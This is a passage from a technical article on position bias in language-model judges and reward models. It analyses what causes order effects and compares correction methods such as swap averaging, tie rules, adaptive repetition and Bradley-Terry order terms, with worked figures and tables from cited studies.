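| yes | yes | 84.1 | 76.8 | 55.2 | 23.7 |
| yes | no | 74.4 | 63.6 | 35.7 | 14.8 |
| no | yes | 82.8 | 76.5 | 57.6 | 27.5 |
| no | no | 74.5 | 74.5 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, is the closest to a pairwise comparison because each question has two options. If the model always answers with one of the two, the share of discordant questions is twice the gap between the two PIQA columns. That gives 14.7% for the ordinary model, 21.6% without position encodings, 12.6% without the causal mask and zero with both removed.

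Either position encodings or a causal mask is therefore enough on its own to make a model order-sensitive. The mask carries order information because each token has a different set of tokens before it. But the table doesn't show how much of an ordinary model's order effect comes from each feature, because removing the position encodings also lowered accuracy on PIQA by about ten points. A less accurate model has smaller content parts, so it flips more often even if its order part stays the same.

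Bito and colleagues ran a similar test on recommendations, where a model ranks 25 films for a user. They listed the films in different orders and measured how well the resulting rankings agreed, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings. An ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.886. Blocking attention between candidates raised the score to 0.919, and combining this with the same starting position for every candidate raised it to 0.988. With the shared starting position alone, the score was 0.539.

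They conclude that attention between candidates is the main source of the order dependence. That conclusion relies on the version with shared positions alone, which had largely stopped working as a recommender. It scored 0.25 on nDCG@5, a standard measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.77 for the ordinary model. When attention was blocked first in the ordinary model, agreement rose by 0.033, and adding shared positions raised it by another 0.069. Both changes matter, and the size of each contribution depends on which is made first.

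*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points to the same two features. It changes how the documents in an input attend to each other, without retraining the model, and reports better results on several tasks, including judging.

The architecture lets order affect the output, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same network can favor the first option on one task and the second on another. Training and the task determine the size and direction of the effect.

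### The training loss permits an order effect

Developers usually train a joint model with log loss, which is −ln of the probability the model gave to the labelled winner. Each example enters the loss in one order, so the loss never compares the model's predictions for the two orders.

Suppose the first response is the preferred one in 70% of the training pairs, and the model has no information about content. The best it can do is output the same probability p every time, with an average loss of

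L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The slope of the loss, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.7. The loss there is 0.611, compared with 0.693 at p = 0.5. The model's log-odds are then ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, in either order, so the content part is zero and the order part is about 0.85.

A model that can judge content has the same incentive. If the imbalance has nothing to do with what the responses say, Bayes' rule adds the log-odds of the slot to the log-odds from the content. With π as the share of training pairs in which the first response wins, the best output is

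l(A,B) = c + ln(π / (1 − π))

This offset improves the predictions for pairs from the same source, because the first response wins more often there. It becomes an error when a developer applies the model to pairs whose order is arbitrary.

If the order part is 0.85 on every pair, only close pairs flip, meaning those to which an unbiased model would give a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. With c = 0.5, the model picks the first slot in both orders, with probabilities of 0.79 and 0.59. With c = 1.5, it picks A in both orders. Flips can therefore occur mostly on close pairs even if the bias is no stronger there, so this pattern doesn't identify the cause of the bias.

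A model can still learn to depend on the order when the labels are balanced across the whole dataset. If the first response wins in 70% of the coding pairs and 30% of an equal number of essay pairs, the overall share is 50%. But a model that can tell code from essays can learn an order part of +0.85 on the code and −0.85 on the essays. Randomising the order within each pair removes both imbalances on average.

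Even with perfectly random order, the loss barely penalizes a small order part. On a pair with no real difference in quality, an order part of 0.4 raises the average loss by only 0.02, from 0.693 to 0.713. On clear-cut pairs, the same order part raises the loss even less. But swapping the order would change the model's verdict on every pair with a content part below 0.4, which is every pair that an unbiased model would give a probability between 0.40 and 0.60.

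### Preferences from earlier training

Developers usually build a judge from a language model already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. Xu and colleagues state that these pretrained weights often carry significant position bias, but they offer no comparison that would test this, such as the same model before and after preference training. General-purpose chat models provide indirect support, since they show strong slot preferences when evaluators simply prompt them to judge. These preferences can't come from the labels of a judge-training dataset, but they could come from the architecture or from comparisons the model saw in earlier fine-tuning.

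A trained model may also inherit preferences for particular verdict words. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found a clear preference for round numbers when they asked GPT-4o to score single responses from 1 to 99 after a short explanation. On MT-Bench, the model gave an average probability of 0.036 to each multiple of 5 and 0.002 to each neighbouring number. A preference for round numbers applies equally to both responses, so it doesn't favour either slot, but a preference for the label "A" favours the first response if that response always carries the label.

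The order part of a yes/no judge combines its preference for the first slot, s, and its preference for the word "yes", y, both on the log-odds scale. If the question is whether the first response is better, the order part is s + y. If the question is whether the second response is better, the order part is s − y, because "yes" now counts for the second slot. Suppose the first question gives an order part of 2, as in the running example, and the second gives 1. Then s is 1.5 and y is 0.5. Separating them takes four runs per pair, two for each question, and assumes that the new wording changes nothing else.

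Xu and colleagues ask the question in only one form, so averaging over the two orders cancels both s and y but can't show whether s or y was larger.

### Labels from a biased teacher

A judge can also learn from another model's verdicts. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) trained judges of several sizes on GPT-4's labels for randomly drawn pairs of answers. The table shows results for these judges before any correction for position, and for GPT-4 itself, as percentages of validation pairs. Consistency and the two slot biases add up to 100%, so pairs that changed between a win and a tie must count towards one slot or the other.

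| Judge | Training examples | Agreement with GPT-4 | Swap consistency | First-slot bias | Second-slot bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 3,500 | 75.9 | 73.5 | 19.8 | 6.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | 100,000 | 83.7 | 82.6 | 12.3 | 5.1 |
| 33 billion parameters | 3,500 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| 33 billion parameters | 100,000 | 90.1 | 87.9 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (teacher) | | | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.1 |

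Every student favoured the first slot, but they didn't get this bias from the teacher, GPT-4, which favoured the second slot by 2 points. The teacher's bias would reach the students through the label imbalance it creates. If the pairs come in random order and ties are ignored, a 2-point bias means the first slot wins about 49% of the labels. The resulting order part is ln(0.49/0.51), or −0.04, which is too small to matter and has the wrong sign to explain the students' preference.

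The students' position bias must come from somewhere else, either from Vicuna, the open chat model they started from, or from the way they read and answer. The judge scores the first answer and then the second, so the first score is already part of its input when it writes the second.

Model size had a larger effect than training data. The 33-billion-parameter judge trained on 3,500 examples had a smaller slot preference than the 7-billion-parameter judge trained on 100,000. Larger judges also agreed more with GPT-4, which fits the idea that their content parts are larger. The second-slot bias stayed near 5% in almost every case. A judge with a fixed order part favouring the first slot would never flip towards the second, so either the order part of these judges varies from pair to pair or some of their flips are noise.

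The prompt format also changed the position preference. Zhu and colleagues gave reference answers at test time to the 7-billion-parameter judge they had trained on 3,500 examples without them. Its net lean towards the first slot doubled, from 13.1 to 26.6 points, while its agreement with GPT-4 fell by less than 3 points. A judge trained and tested with reference answers had a net lean of only 4.3 points. An unfamiliar format seems to make a judge rely more on position, and a reference answer it has learned to use gives it more content to judge by.

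### Does written reasoning reduce the effect?

Reasoning might strengthen the effect of content on the verdict, because the judge has to write out what is wrong with each answer before it chooses. It could also magnify an early mistake. If the explanation opens by praising whichever response came first, the verdict will tend to favor that response.

Zhu and colleagues trained two versions of their 7-billion-parameter judge on 3,500 examples each, one that gave its scores first and one that wrote an explanation first. With the explanation first, the net lean towards the first slot fell from 13.11 to 4.50 points, but consistency rose only from 73.45% to 74.39%. Agreement with GPT-4 was almost unchanged, at 75.87% and 75.54%.

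They conclude that explaining first can alleviate position bias. It reduced the net lean but barely reduced the total number of flips. On the 5,000 validation pairs, flips towards the first slot fell by about 239, while flips towards the second rose by about 192. Only 47 fewer pairs changed their verdict when the order was swapped, which could be chance. The explanation may have replaced a steady preference with random variation. Rerunning each pair in the same order would have tested this, but the published comparison doesn't include such reruns.

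Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B as judges, with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. They used the model's verdict probabilities to compute the average judgment in each order, then measured the distance between the two averages. The table shows this distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the judge had to choose one of two responses.

| Judge and benchmark | Mean difference, with reasoning | Mean difference, without | Mean squared difference, with reasoning | Mean squared difference, without |
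|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.108 | 0.132 | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.357 | 0.329 | 0.193 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 0.312 | 0.355 | 0.174 | 0.172 |

The squared difference was lower without reasoning in all 20 comparisons, which also covered finer verdict scales and numerical scores. The plain difference was lower without reasoning in 13 of the 20.

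On RewardBench, GPT-4o put nearly all its probability on one verdict after writing an explanation, whether or not that verdict was right. With reasoning, the mean difference between the two orders and the mean squared difference are almost equal (0.086 and 0.083). A number equals its own square only at 0 and 1, so for nearly every pair, swapping the order must have either left the verdict unchanged or reversed it completely, with about 8% reversing. Without reasoning, the mean difference is the same but comes from many smaller shifts.

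The JudgeLM experiment counted flips and the later study measured how far probabilities moved, so their results don't contradict each other. A pair that moves from 0.6 to 0.4 when the order changes counts as one flip, and so does a pair that moves from 0.99 to 0.01, but their squared differences are 0.04 and 0.96. The larger swings with reasoning do more harm when the probability serves as a training reward. Neither study found that reasoning reliably lowers the number of flips.

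Reasoning can also improve accuracy while strengthening the order effect. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over both orders, was 74.2% with reasoning and 68.6% without. GPT-4o was less accurate with reasoning (88.6%) than without it (90.5%).

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank several responses, either directly or after comparing them two at a time. The intermediate comparisons depended less on position than the direct ranking did. On one dataset, the correlation between position and judgment was 0.086 for the comparisons and 0.118 for the direct ranking, and it was also lower for the comparisons on the other two datasets. The direct ranking was still more accurate.

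The 2025 study used one prompt for each setting and one explanation per judgment. A judge's probability after one explanation looks more certain than its average verdict over many explanations, so part of the rise in squared difference may come from using only one. Both studies predate current reasoning models. Long reasoning doesn't guarantee order symmetry, since RRM-7B, which reasons before it decides, had the largest order gap of the five judges Xu, Liu and colleagues tested.

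### Causes that remain entangled

The JudgeLM students' bias toward the first answer has at least three possible sources that the experiment can't separate: Vicuna's weights, the causal mask with its position encodings, and the fixed order in which the judge writes its two scores. Asking the judge to score the second answer first would isolate the effect of the scoring order. The other two are harder to separate because Vicuna's weights were trained with the same mask and encodings. Egressy and Stühmer had to retrain Gemma after each architectural change, so their versions differ in weights too.

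The effect of label imbalance should be easier to isolate. A developer could train the same model on the same pairs three times, with the preferred response first in 50%, 60% and 70% of them. If the loss is the cause, the average order part should rise by 0.41 from 50% to 60% and by a further 0.44 from 60% to 70%, whatever bias the model started with. The order part at 50% would then measure the effect of everything else, including the pretrained weights. No such test is reported for JudgeLM or the yes/no model of Xu and colleagues, so it is unclear how much of their order effect came from their training data and how much was there already.

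## What does averaging over both orders fix?

Swap averaging lets an evaluator remove the order effect from a verdict without knowing what caused the effect. The evaluator runs the model on a pair in both orders, aligns the two outputs to the same response and averages them. This requires no retraining and works with any model the evaluator can run twice.

### Two averages, one winner

The outputs can go into the average as probabilities or as log-odds. The probability average for response A is

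P(A beats B) = (p(A,B) + 1 − p(B,A)) / 2

Here 1 − p(B,A) is A's probability when B comes first. The log-odds average is

L(A beats B) = (l(A,B) − l(B,A)) / 2

This is the content part c from the first section, and σ(c) turns it back into a probability.

Both averages are antisymmetric, no matter how biased the model is. Swapping A and B turns the probability average into (p(B,A) + 1 − p(A,B)) / 2, which is 1 minus its original value. It also reverses the sign of the log-odds average.

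If the two responses are identical, both orders give the model the same input, so p(A,B) = p(B,A) and l(A,B) = l(B,A). The probability average is then 0.5, and the log-odds average is 0, which is also a probability of 0.5. Xu and colleagues list this as an advantage of the probability average. The 0.5 result is exact for a model that always returns the same probability for the same input. A generative judge that samples its verdicts reaches 0.5 only on average.

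The two averages also give the same winner on every pair. The probability average favours A when it is above 0.5, which happens when p(A,B) > p(B,A). The log-odds average favours A when l(A,B) > l(B,A). These conditions are equivalent because log-odds increase with probability.

They differ in strength. In terms of the content and order parts, the probability average is

P(A beats B) = (σ(c + o) + σ(c − o)) / 2

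With no order part, the average equals σ(c). As the order part grows in either direction, the average moves towards 0.5, because the logistic curve flattens near 0 and 1. In the running example, c = 1 and o = 2. Putting A first raises its probability by 0.222, from 0.731 to 0.953, while putting A second lowers it by 0.462, to 0.269. The table keeps c at 1 and varies o.

| Order part o | A's probability, A first | A's probability, B first | Probability average | Log-odds average, as a probability |
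|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.611 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.018 | 0.508 | 0.731 |

Either method works for picking a winner. The choice matters when the score itself is used, as in a training reward or a rule that keeps only pairs scoring above 0.7.

Whether the log-odds average or the probability average gives the right preference strength depends on how the order effect works. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan et al., 2026), a method for combining many AI judges with a few human labels, assumes that each judge adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. Under that assumption, the log-odds average recovers the underlying preference, while the probability average pulls it toward 50% and distorts any ranking fitted to the averaged values. On another view, a model that gives A 0.95 in one order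 and 0.27 in the other has no settled preference, and the probability average of 0.611 is a fair summary of its uncertainty. The two numbers alone can't show which view is right, but human labels could, by showing whether A wins closer to 61% of such pairs (the probability average) or 73% (the log-odds average).

The log-odds average can't be computed for every judge. If a generative judge picks A in all five verdicts sampled in one order, its estimated log-odds for that order are infinite. If it picks B in all five verdicts sampled in the other order, the log-odds average is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, whereas the probability average is 0.5. Judges that write numerical scores allow a third kind of average. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) collects k scores for each response in each order, averages each response's 2k scores and picks the response with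 the higher mean.

Some evaluators use more than two runs. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) has a model choose between two texts labelled "1" and "2", and averages over four versions of each pair: the original, one with the labels swapped, one with the order reversed, and one with both changes. Two runs are enough to cancel a slot preference and a label preference if their effects add, as with the yes/no judge in the previous section. The other two runs help when the preferences interact.

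### What convexity guarantees

Let u and v be A's probabilities in the two orders, so u = p(A,B) and v = 1 − p(B,A). If the label favours A, a prediction p has a squared error of (1 − p)² and a log loss of −ln p. Both are convex functions of p, which means that a straight line joining two points on the curve never passes below the curve. The midpoint of that line is the mean of the two single-order losses. The curve at the same place is the loss of the averaged prediction. Therefore

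loss((u + v) / 2) ≤ (loss(u) + loss(v)) / 2

If the label favours B, the losses become p² and −ln(1 − p), which are also convex, so the inequality still holds.

Averaging the predictions from the two orders reduces squared error by exactly (u − v)² / 4 relative to the mean error of the separate orders, whichever response the label favours. In the running example, u is 0.953 and v is 0.269. If A is the better response, the two orders have squared errors of 0.002 and 0.534, with a mean of 0.268. The averaged prediction has a squared error of 0.152. The reduction is 0.117, a quarter of 0.684².

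That squared difference is the order effect from the section on measurement, so an evaluator can calculate the reduction in error without labels. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured a mean squared difference of 0.193 for Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench when it reasoned first, so averaging would lower its mean squared error by about 0.048. For GPT-4o without reasoning, they measured 0.037, so the reduction would be about 0.009.

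The log-odds average has the same guarantee for log loss but not for squared error, because log loss, ln(1 + e^(−l)), is convex in the log-odds l and squared error is not. Suppose A is better but the model has c = −3 and o = 3. The two orders give A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.002, and their mean squared error is 0.62. The log-odds average gives A a probability of 0.047, for a squared error of 0.91, while the probability average gives 0.251, for a squared error of 0.56. When the content part c favors the wrong option, the log-odds average is more confident in that option than the probability average is.

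For a convex loss, averaging the predictions from both orders gives a loss no higher than the mean loss of the two orders, which is the expected loss from picking one order at random. The average can still do worse than the better order on a given pair. *Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) proves a more general result for ensembles, which are groups of predictors whose outputs are averaged. If the loss is convex and the members are exchangeable, meaning that their sequence makes no difference statistically, the expected loss never rises as the ensemble grows. The two runs, one for each presentation order, are exchangeable when they are listed in random sequence.

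### Why accuracy has no such guarantee

Averaging over both orders can lower accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls, and a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 at that point is not convex.

If the model picks the same response in both orders, u and v are on the same side of 0.5, so their average is too, and the verdict doesn't change. If it picks different responses, u and v are on opposite sides, and the average falls on the side of whichever is further from 0.5, so the final verdict is the more confident of the two.

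Let R be the share of pairs that the model judges correctly in both orders, D the share of discordant pairs, and h the share of discordant pairs on which the more confident order is right. Then

accuracy of the average = R + hD

mean accuracy of the two single orders = R + D / 2

gain from averaging = D(h − 1/2)

Averaging improves accuracy only if the more confident order is right on more than half the discordant pairs, where the two orders give different answers. For the 1,000 invented pairs in the measurement section, both orders are right on 62% of pairs (R) and 25% are discordant (D), so a single order is right 74.5% of the time on average. If the more confident order is right on 60% of the discordant pairs (h = 0.6), averaging raises accuracy to 77%. If h is 0.4, averaging lowers it to 72%.

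The formula also gives an upper limit on the benefit. In the 21-judge audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict on 3.5% of MT-Bench pairs when the order was swapped. Even if the order in which it was more confident gave the right verdict on every one of those pairs, averaging would add only 1.75 percentage points of accuracy.

The more confident order is right exactly when the content part, c, has the right sign, so h measures how well the model judges content on the pairs where order matters most. A model with some skill on those pairs should have h above one half. But c also includes every bias that stays with a response when the responses swap places, and averaging over both orders can't remove those biases. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical typed decision model (a model that returns a probability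 for each allowed answer and writes no text) from 99% to 42%.

On pairs where the worse answer looks more attractive, h could easily fall below one half, and averaging would then reduce accuracy. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), which is mostly about length and format biases, reports that a majority vote over both orders did not help in one of its ranking experiments. *Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* similarly finds that, once an ensemble of independent members is large enough, adding more members keeps lowering its classification error if it settles on the true label and keeps raising it if it settles on a wrong one.

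### A test on real accuracy figures

Xu and colleagues reported accuracy on three test sets for each order and for the probability average. The IID set contains Chinese-language data like the training data, and the OOD set contains prompts from outside that distribution. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Test set | Front | Back | Average of both orders | Gain over the mean of front and back | Gain over the better order |
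|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 0.683 | 0.684 | 0.695 | 0.0115 | 0.011 |
| OOD | 0.744 | 0.705 | 0.744 | 0.0195 | 0 |
| RewardBench | 0.895 | 0.902 | 0.910 | 0.0115 | 0.008 |

They write that the average "consistently surpasses" the front and back accuracies. It does on two of the three sets, but on the OOD set it equals the front accuracy to three decimal places.

Averaging over both orders beat the mean accuracy of the two single orders on all three sets, so h was above one half on each. How far above depends on the share of discordant pairs, which isn't reported. If 10% of the pairs were discordant, h would be about 0.6 on the IID set and RewardBench and 0.7 on the OOD set. The table also has no error bars, so the three gains are weaker evidence than they appear. At the same 10%, a gain of 1.15 points would be four standard deviations from chance on a test set of 3,000 pairs, but only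 1.6 on a set of 500.

The tie on the OOD set matters less than it might seem, because the front order was better on that set and the back order was better on the other two. A developer who used one order for all three sets would have done worse on at least two of them than by averaging both orders.

Xu and colleagues also say that averaging works like a model ensemble and reduces variance, which is true, but the reduction is perhaps small. If the random errors of the two runs have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of a single run. Independent errors would halve the variance, but two runs of the same network on the same two texts probably make many of the same errors, so most of the variance remains. This model also had less order effect to remove than an ordinary one, since its training already included both orders of each pair.

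### Declaring a tie instead

The older remedy is to accept a winner only if it wins in both orders. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) run the judge twice and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, which they call the conservative approach. Their "more aggressive" alternative is to assign positions at random. This needs one run per pair and gives the right result on average over many pairs, but each verdict can still depend on the order. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) apply the tie rule when they compare fine-tuned models in *PandaLM*, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends it.

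When a judge returns only a verdict, the tie rule gives the same result as averaging probabilities. Each verdict counts as 1 or 0 for A, so the mean is 1, 0.5 or 0, and 0.5 is a tie. The two methods differ only when the judge also gives probabilities. In the running example, the tie rule gives a tie, while both averages favour A.

If a tie earns half credit, the tie rule's accuracy is R + D/2, the mean of the accuracies in the two single orders. Averaging probabilities does better than this when h is above one half and worse when it is below. The tie rule is therefore safer when an evaluator has no reason to trust the judge's confidence on close pairs.

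The share of pairs the rule leaves undecided depends on the judge and the pairs. Zheng and colleagues tested judges on pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, which were similar enough that people sometimes couldn't choose between them. GPT-4 gave the same result in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first on 75.0% of pairs, which the rule would turn into ties, and its output had the wrong format on the other 1.2%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) sampled 1,120 answer pairs and found conflicting verdicts on 25.3% of them for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B.

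Zhu and colleagues object in *JudgeLM* that the tie rule doubles evaluation time, is a compromise, and doesn't make the judge itself more reliable. The last point is right in that the model still can't separate the discordant pairs, and the rule adds no accuracy when ties earn half credit. But the combined verdict no longer depends on the order, which is all that many evaluators want. The time objection is weaker for small judges. They report that the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM judges 5,000 pairs in 3 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, so a second order would take another 3 minutes.

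### Reporting the order-sensitive pairs separately

A tie, or an averaged score near 0.5, can mean either that the judge finds two responses equal or that its answer depends on their order. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) separate these cases with a step they call order folding. Four language models each wrote a research proposal for 200 small groups of papers, which gave 1,200 pairs of proposals. A judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared every pair in both orders and chose the same proposal both times on 950 pairs. Wang and colleagues report the other 250 in a separate list alongside the ranking and leave them out of the Bradley-Terry fit. They argue that a symmetric average would erase the fact that the judge couldn't resolve these pairs.

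An evaluator can avoid that loss by publishing both o and c, which together preserve both outputs. Folding makes the winner look stronger because it leaves out order-sensitive pairs, which tend to be close. The table gives three of the six match-ups, with 200 pairs each and win rates calculated from the published counts.

| Match-up | Wins for the first-named model | Wins for the second-named model | Order-sensitive | Win rate, stable pairs only | Win rate, order-sensitive pairs as half |
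|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 | 154 | 7 | 39 | 95.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 38 | 72 | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93 | 46 | 61 | 66.9% | 61.8% |

The ranking of the four models didn't change when order-sensitive pairs counted as ties. A stricter test gave each of these pairs to whichever model would most disrupt the ranking. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still ranked above GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but the order within each of those two groups could flip. GPT-5.2 leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 52 stable wins, which the 72 order-sensitive pairs between them could overturn. Its lead of 147 over GLM-5 is too large for their 39 order-sensitive pairs to reverse.

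The label "order-sensitive" also covers any pair that the judge called a tie in at least one order. This includes pairs tied in both orders, which show no order effect, so 250 is an upper limit on the number of pairs that order affected.

### Discarding only the unstable evidence

When two responses are swapped, a judge may keep its verdict on one aspect of the comparison and change it on another. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić et al., 2026) checks for this when predicting which of two pieces of code people will prefer. A language model first writes criteria for the task, such as correctness or visual quality. A judge then compares the responses on each criterion, answering A, B, tie or insufficient evidence, and repeats each comparison with the responses swapped. The method drops any criterion on which the two answers disagree after the swapped labels are mapped back. A final judge reads the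 remaining criterion verdicts along with the original responses and picks the winner.

This keeps more information than calling the whole pair a tie. If the judge prefers A for correctness in both orders but its style preference changes with the order, the final judge still receives the correctness verdict.

Adding the filter raised accuracy on 3,785 held-out pairs from 63.6% to 64.6%, a gain of about 38 pairs that may not be reliable. If the filter changed the outcome on 400 pairs, for example, chance alone would produce a net difference with a standard deviation of 20 pairs, so a gain of 38 would be just under two standard deviations.

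The filter also doesn't remove order effects from the final judge, which sees the two responses in only one order. Its overall verdict can still depend on which response came first, even when every criterion verdict it reads is stable. Making the whole procedure antisymmetric would require running the final judge again with the responses swapped.

### Paying for the second run only where it helps

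Running both orders doubles the compute but not necessarily the waiting time, since the two runs can go in parallel. The extra compute matters most when there are already many pairs.

Whether running a judge in both orders is worth the extra cost depends on the judge. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that all eight typed decision models it tested changed verdicts when the answers were swapped, while the 2026 LLM judges hardly did. The typed models were also 37 times cheaper, so running one in both orders costs about an eighteenth as much as a single LLM verdict.

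For judges that sample their verdicts, two runs may not be enough, because each run adds its own randomness. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) use a majority vote over 24 runs, 12 in each order, as their standard. Accuracy stopped improving beyond 24 runs, and they look for ways to reach the same result with fewer.

One method runs both orders once and stops if one response has a majority. If the verdicts conflict, it runs both orders again, for up to 12 rounds. When the judge can't declare ties, each conflicting round adds one vote to each side, so the method repeats until both orders pick the same winner or it reaches the limit.

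This stopping rule has a neat property if the runs are independent. In any round, both orders pick A with probability uv and both pick B with probability (1 − u)(1 − v). The ratio of the two is

[u / (1 − u)] × [v / (1 − v)] = e^(c + o) × e^(c − o) = e^(2c)

The order part cancels, so with no limit on the number of rounds, A wins with probability σ(2c), however strong the judge's slot preference is. The slot preference only affects how many rounds it takes to reach a verdict. In the running example, A wins 88% of the time, and the two orders agree in 29% of rounds, so a verdict takes 3.4 rounds on average, or about seven runs.

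Vardasbi and colleagues justify early stopping differently. They found that at a temperature of 0.1, at least one of the two orders nearly always gave the same verdict in all 12 repetitions. The exceptions were 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs across three unnamed models and five datasets. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that the steady order is the one in which the model's slot preference and content preference favor the same item. That fits the two-part split, since the log-odds are furthest from zero when the two preferences agree.

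The table gives the average number of runs per pair, which is 2 when both orders run once and 24 for the fixed majority vote. The alignment task uses four datasets of preferred and rejected answers. In the re-ranking task, the judge picks which of two documents is more relevant to a search query. The confidence-based version also asks the judge how sure it is and allows fewer repetitions when one response seems clearly ahead.

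| Task and model | Early stopping | Confidence-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, model 1 | 3.60 | 2.69 |
| Alignment, model 2 | 3.33 | 2.59 |
| Alignment, model 3 | 9.43 | 4.71 |
| Re-ranking, model 1 | 3.58 | 2.65 |
| Re-ranking, model 2 | 3.11 | 2.43 |
| Re-ranking, model 3 | 4.83 | 2.93 |

Early stopping matched the accuracy of the 24-run vote with 81% fewer runs. The confidence-based version used 87% fewer but lost a little accuracy. Few evaluators would use 24 runs, though, and early stopping takes 1.6 to 4.7 times as many runs as running both orders once.

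Both methods were clearly more accurate than running each order once. Part of that gain may come from how the study scores ties. A single round ends in a tie whenever the two orders disagree, and if a tie counts as a wrong answer, any procedure that repeats until it finds a winner will look better. Scoring ties as half correct would show how much of the improvement comes from better verdicts.

The same study shows why it helps to judge each pair in both orders. On the Orca-DPO dataset, model 2 favoured the first slot on 24.7% of pairs and the second on 29.2%. Its net preference was small, but more than half its verdicts depended on the order or varied between runs. Both averages remove the order effect from each pair separately, so they work even when the direction of the effect changes between pairs.

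### A judge that always picks one slot

Suppose a judge always picks the first slot, regardless of the responses. The probability that it prefers response A is 1 when A comes first and 0 when A comes second, so the average is 0.5 for every pair. Averaging has removed the bias completely, but the result contains no information about the responses. The tie rule therefore always returns a tie, and adaptive repetition reaches its limit without finding a winner.

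Gondara and colleagues tested three judges, including Nemotron-3-Nano, on a scale from −2 to +2. Across 500 pairs shown in both orders, the part of Nemotron's score due to position averaged +0.89 in favour of the first slot. Its preference between the response under test and a fixed comparison response was −0.07 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.00), compared with −0.52 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same kind of pairs. Averaging over both orders would correct Nemotron's large slot bias but leave a verdict barely distinguishable from indifference.

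If a judge reports log-odds, averaging them may recover a preference that is lost when averaging probabilities. In the last row of the first table, o is 5 and c is 1. The model picks the first slot with near certainty in both orders, so the probability average for A is 0.508, close to chance. The log-odds average still gives A 0.731, because the model was slightly less sure of the first slot when B was in it. An evaluator can test whether such small differences carry real information about quality by checking the sign of c against human labels on the discordant pairs alone.

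## Can the order effect be estimated and subtracted?

Swap averaging requires running every pair twice, and it can't correct verdicts that someone else collected in only one order. If a judge adds roughly the same amount to the first slot's log-odds in every comparison, an evaluator can estimate that amount from a set of comparisons and subtract it from each one.

### A Bradley-Terry model with an order term

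In 1977 Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver extended the Bradley-Terry model to comparisons in which the order matters. The same form fits home advantage in sport, where a team's chances depend on the venue as well as the opponent. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, apply it to panels of language-model judges that compare the outputs of several candidate models. In its simplest form, the log-odds that a judge picks the response in the first slot are

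l = γ(s_first − s_second) + β

Here s is the score of the candidate model that wrote the response, and it is the same for all judges. Each judge has a sensitivity γ, which sets how strongly a score difference affects its choice, and a constant β for the first slot, which is negative if the judge favours the second. The content part is γ times the score difference, and the order part is β, which is now the same for every pair. With β = 2, as in the running example, the judge picks the first of two equally good responses 88% of the time.

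In DIAL, Cai and colleagues drop γ and give each judge its own scores, so the ranking can differ between judges. Liu and colleagues keep one ranking and add terms for response length and for whether a response comes from the judge's own model family.

Flips alone are enough to estimate β. Suppose a judge compares a pair once in each order and the two verdicts are independent. The first slot wins both times with probability σ(c + β)σ(β − c), and the second slot wins both times with probability (1 − σ(c + β))(1 − σ(β − c)). The ratio of the two is

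e^(c + β) × e^(β − c) = e^(2β)

The content part cancels, so β is half the logarithm of the ratio of first-slot flips to second-slot flips. The 1,000 invented pairs in the measurement section had 190 flips to the first slot and 60 to the second, so β is ½ ln(190/60), or 0.58. A judge with this β would pick the first of two equal responses 64% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues estimated position constants for three judges on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, and counted the flips. Their constant is half the order part, so the last column doubles it. The second-to-last column applies the flip formula to their counts.

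| Judge | Flips to first slot | Flips to second slot | Neither pattern | β from the flips | β from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | −1.16 | −1.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
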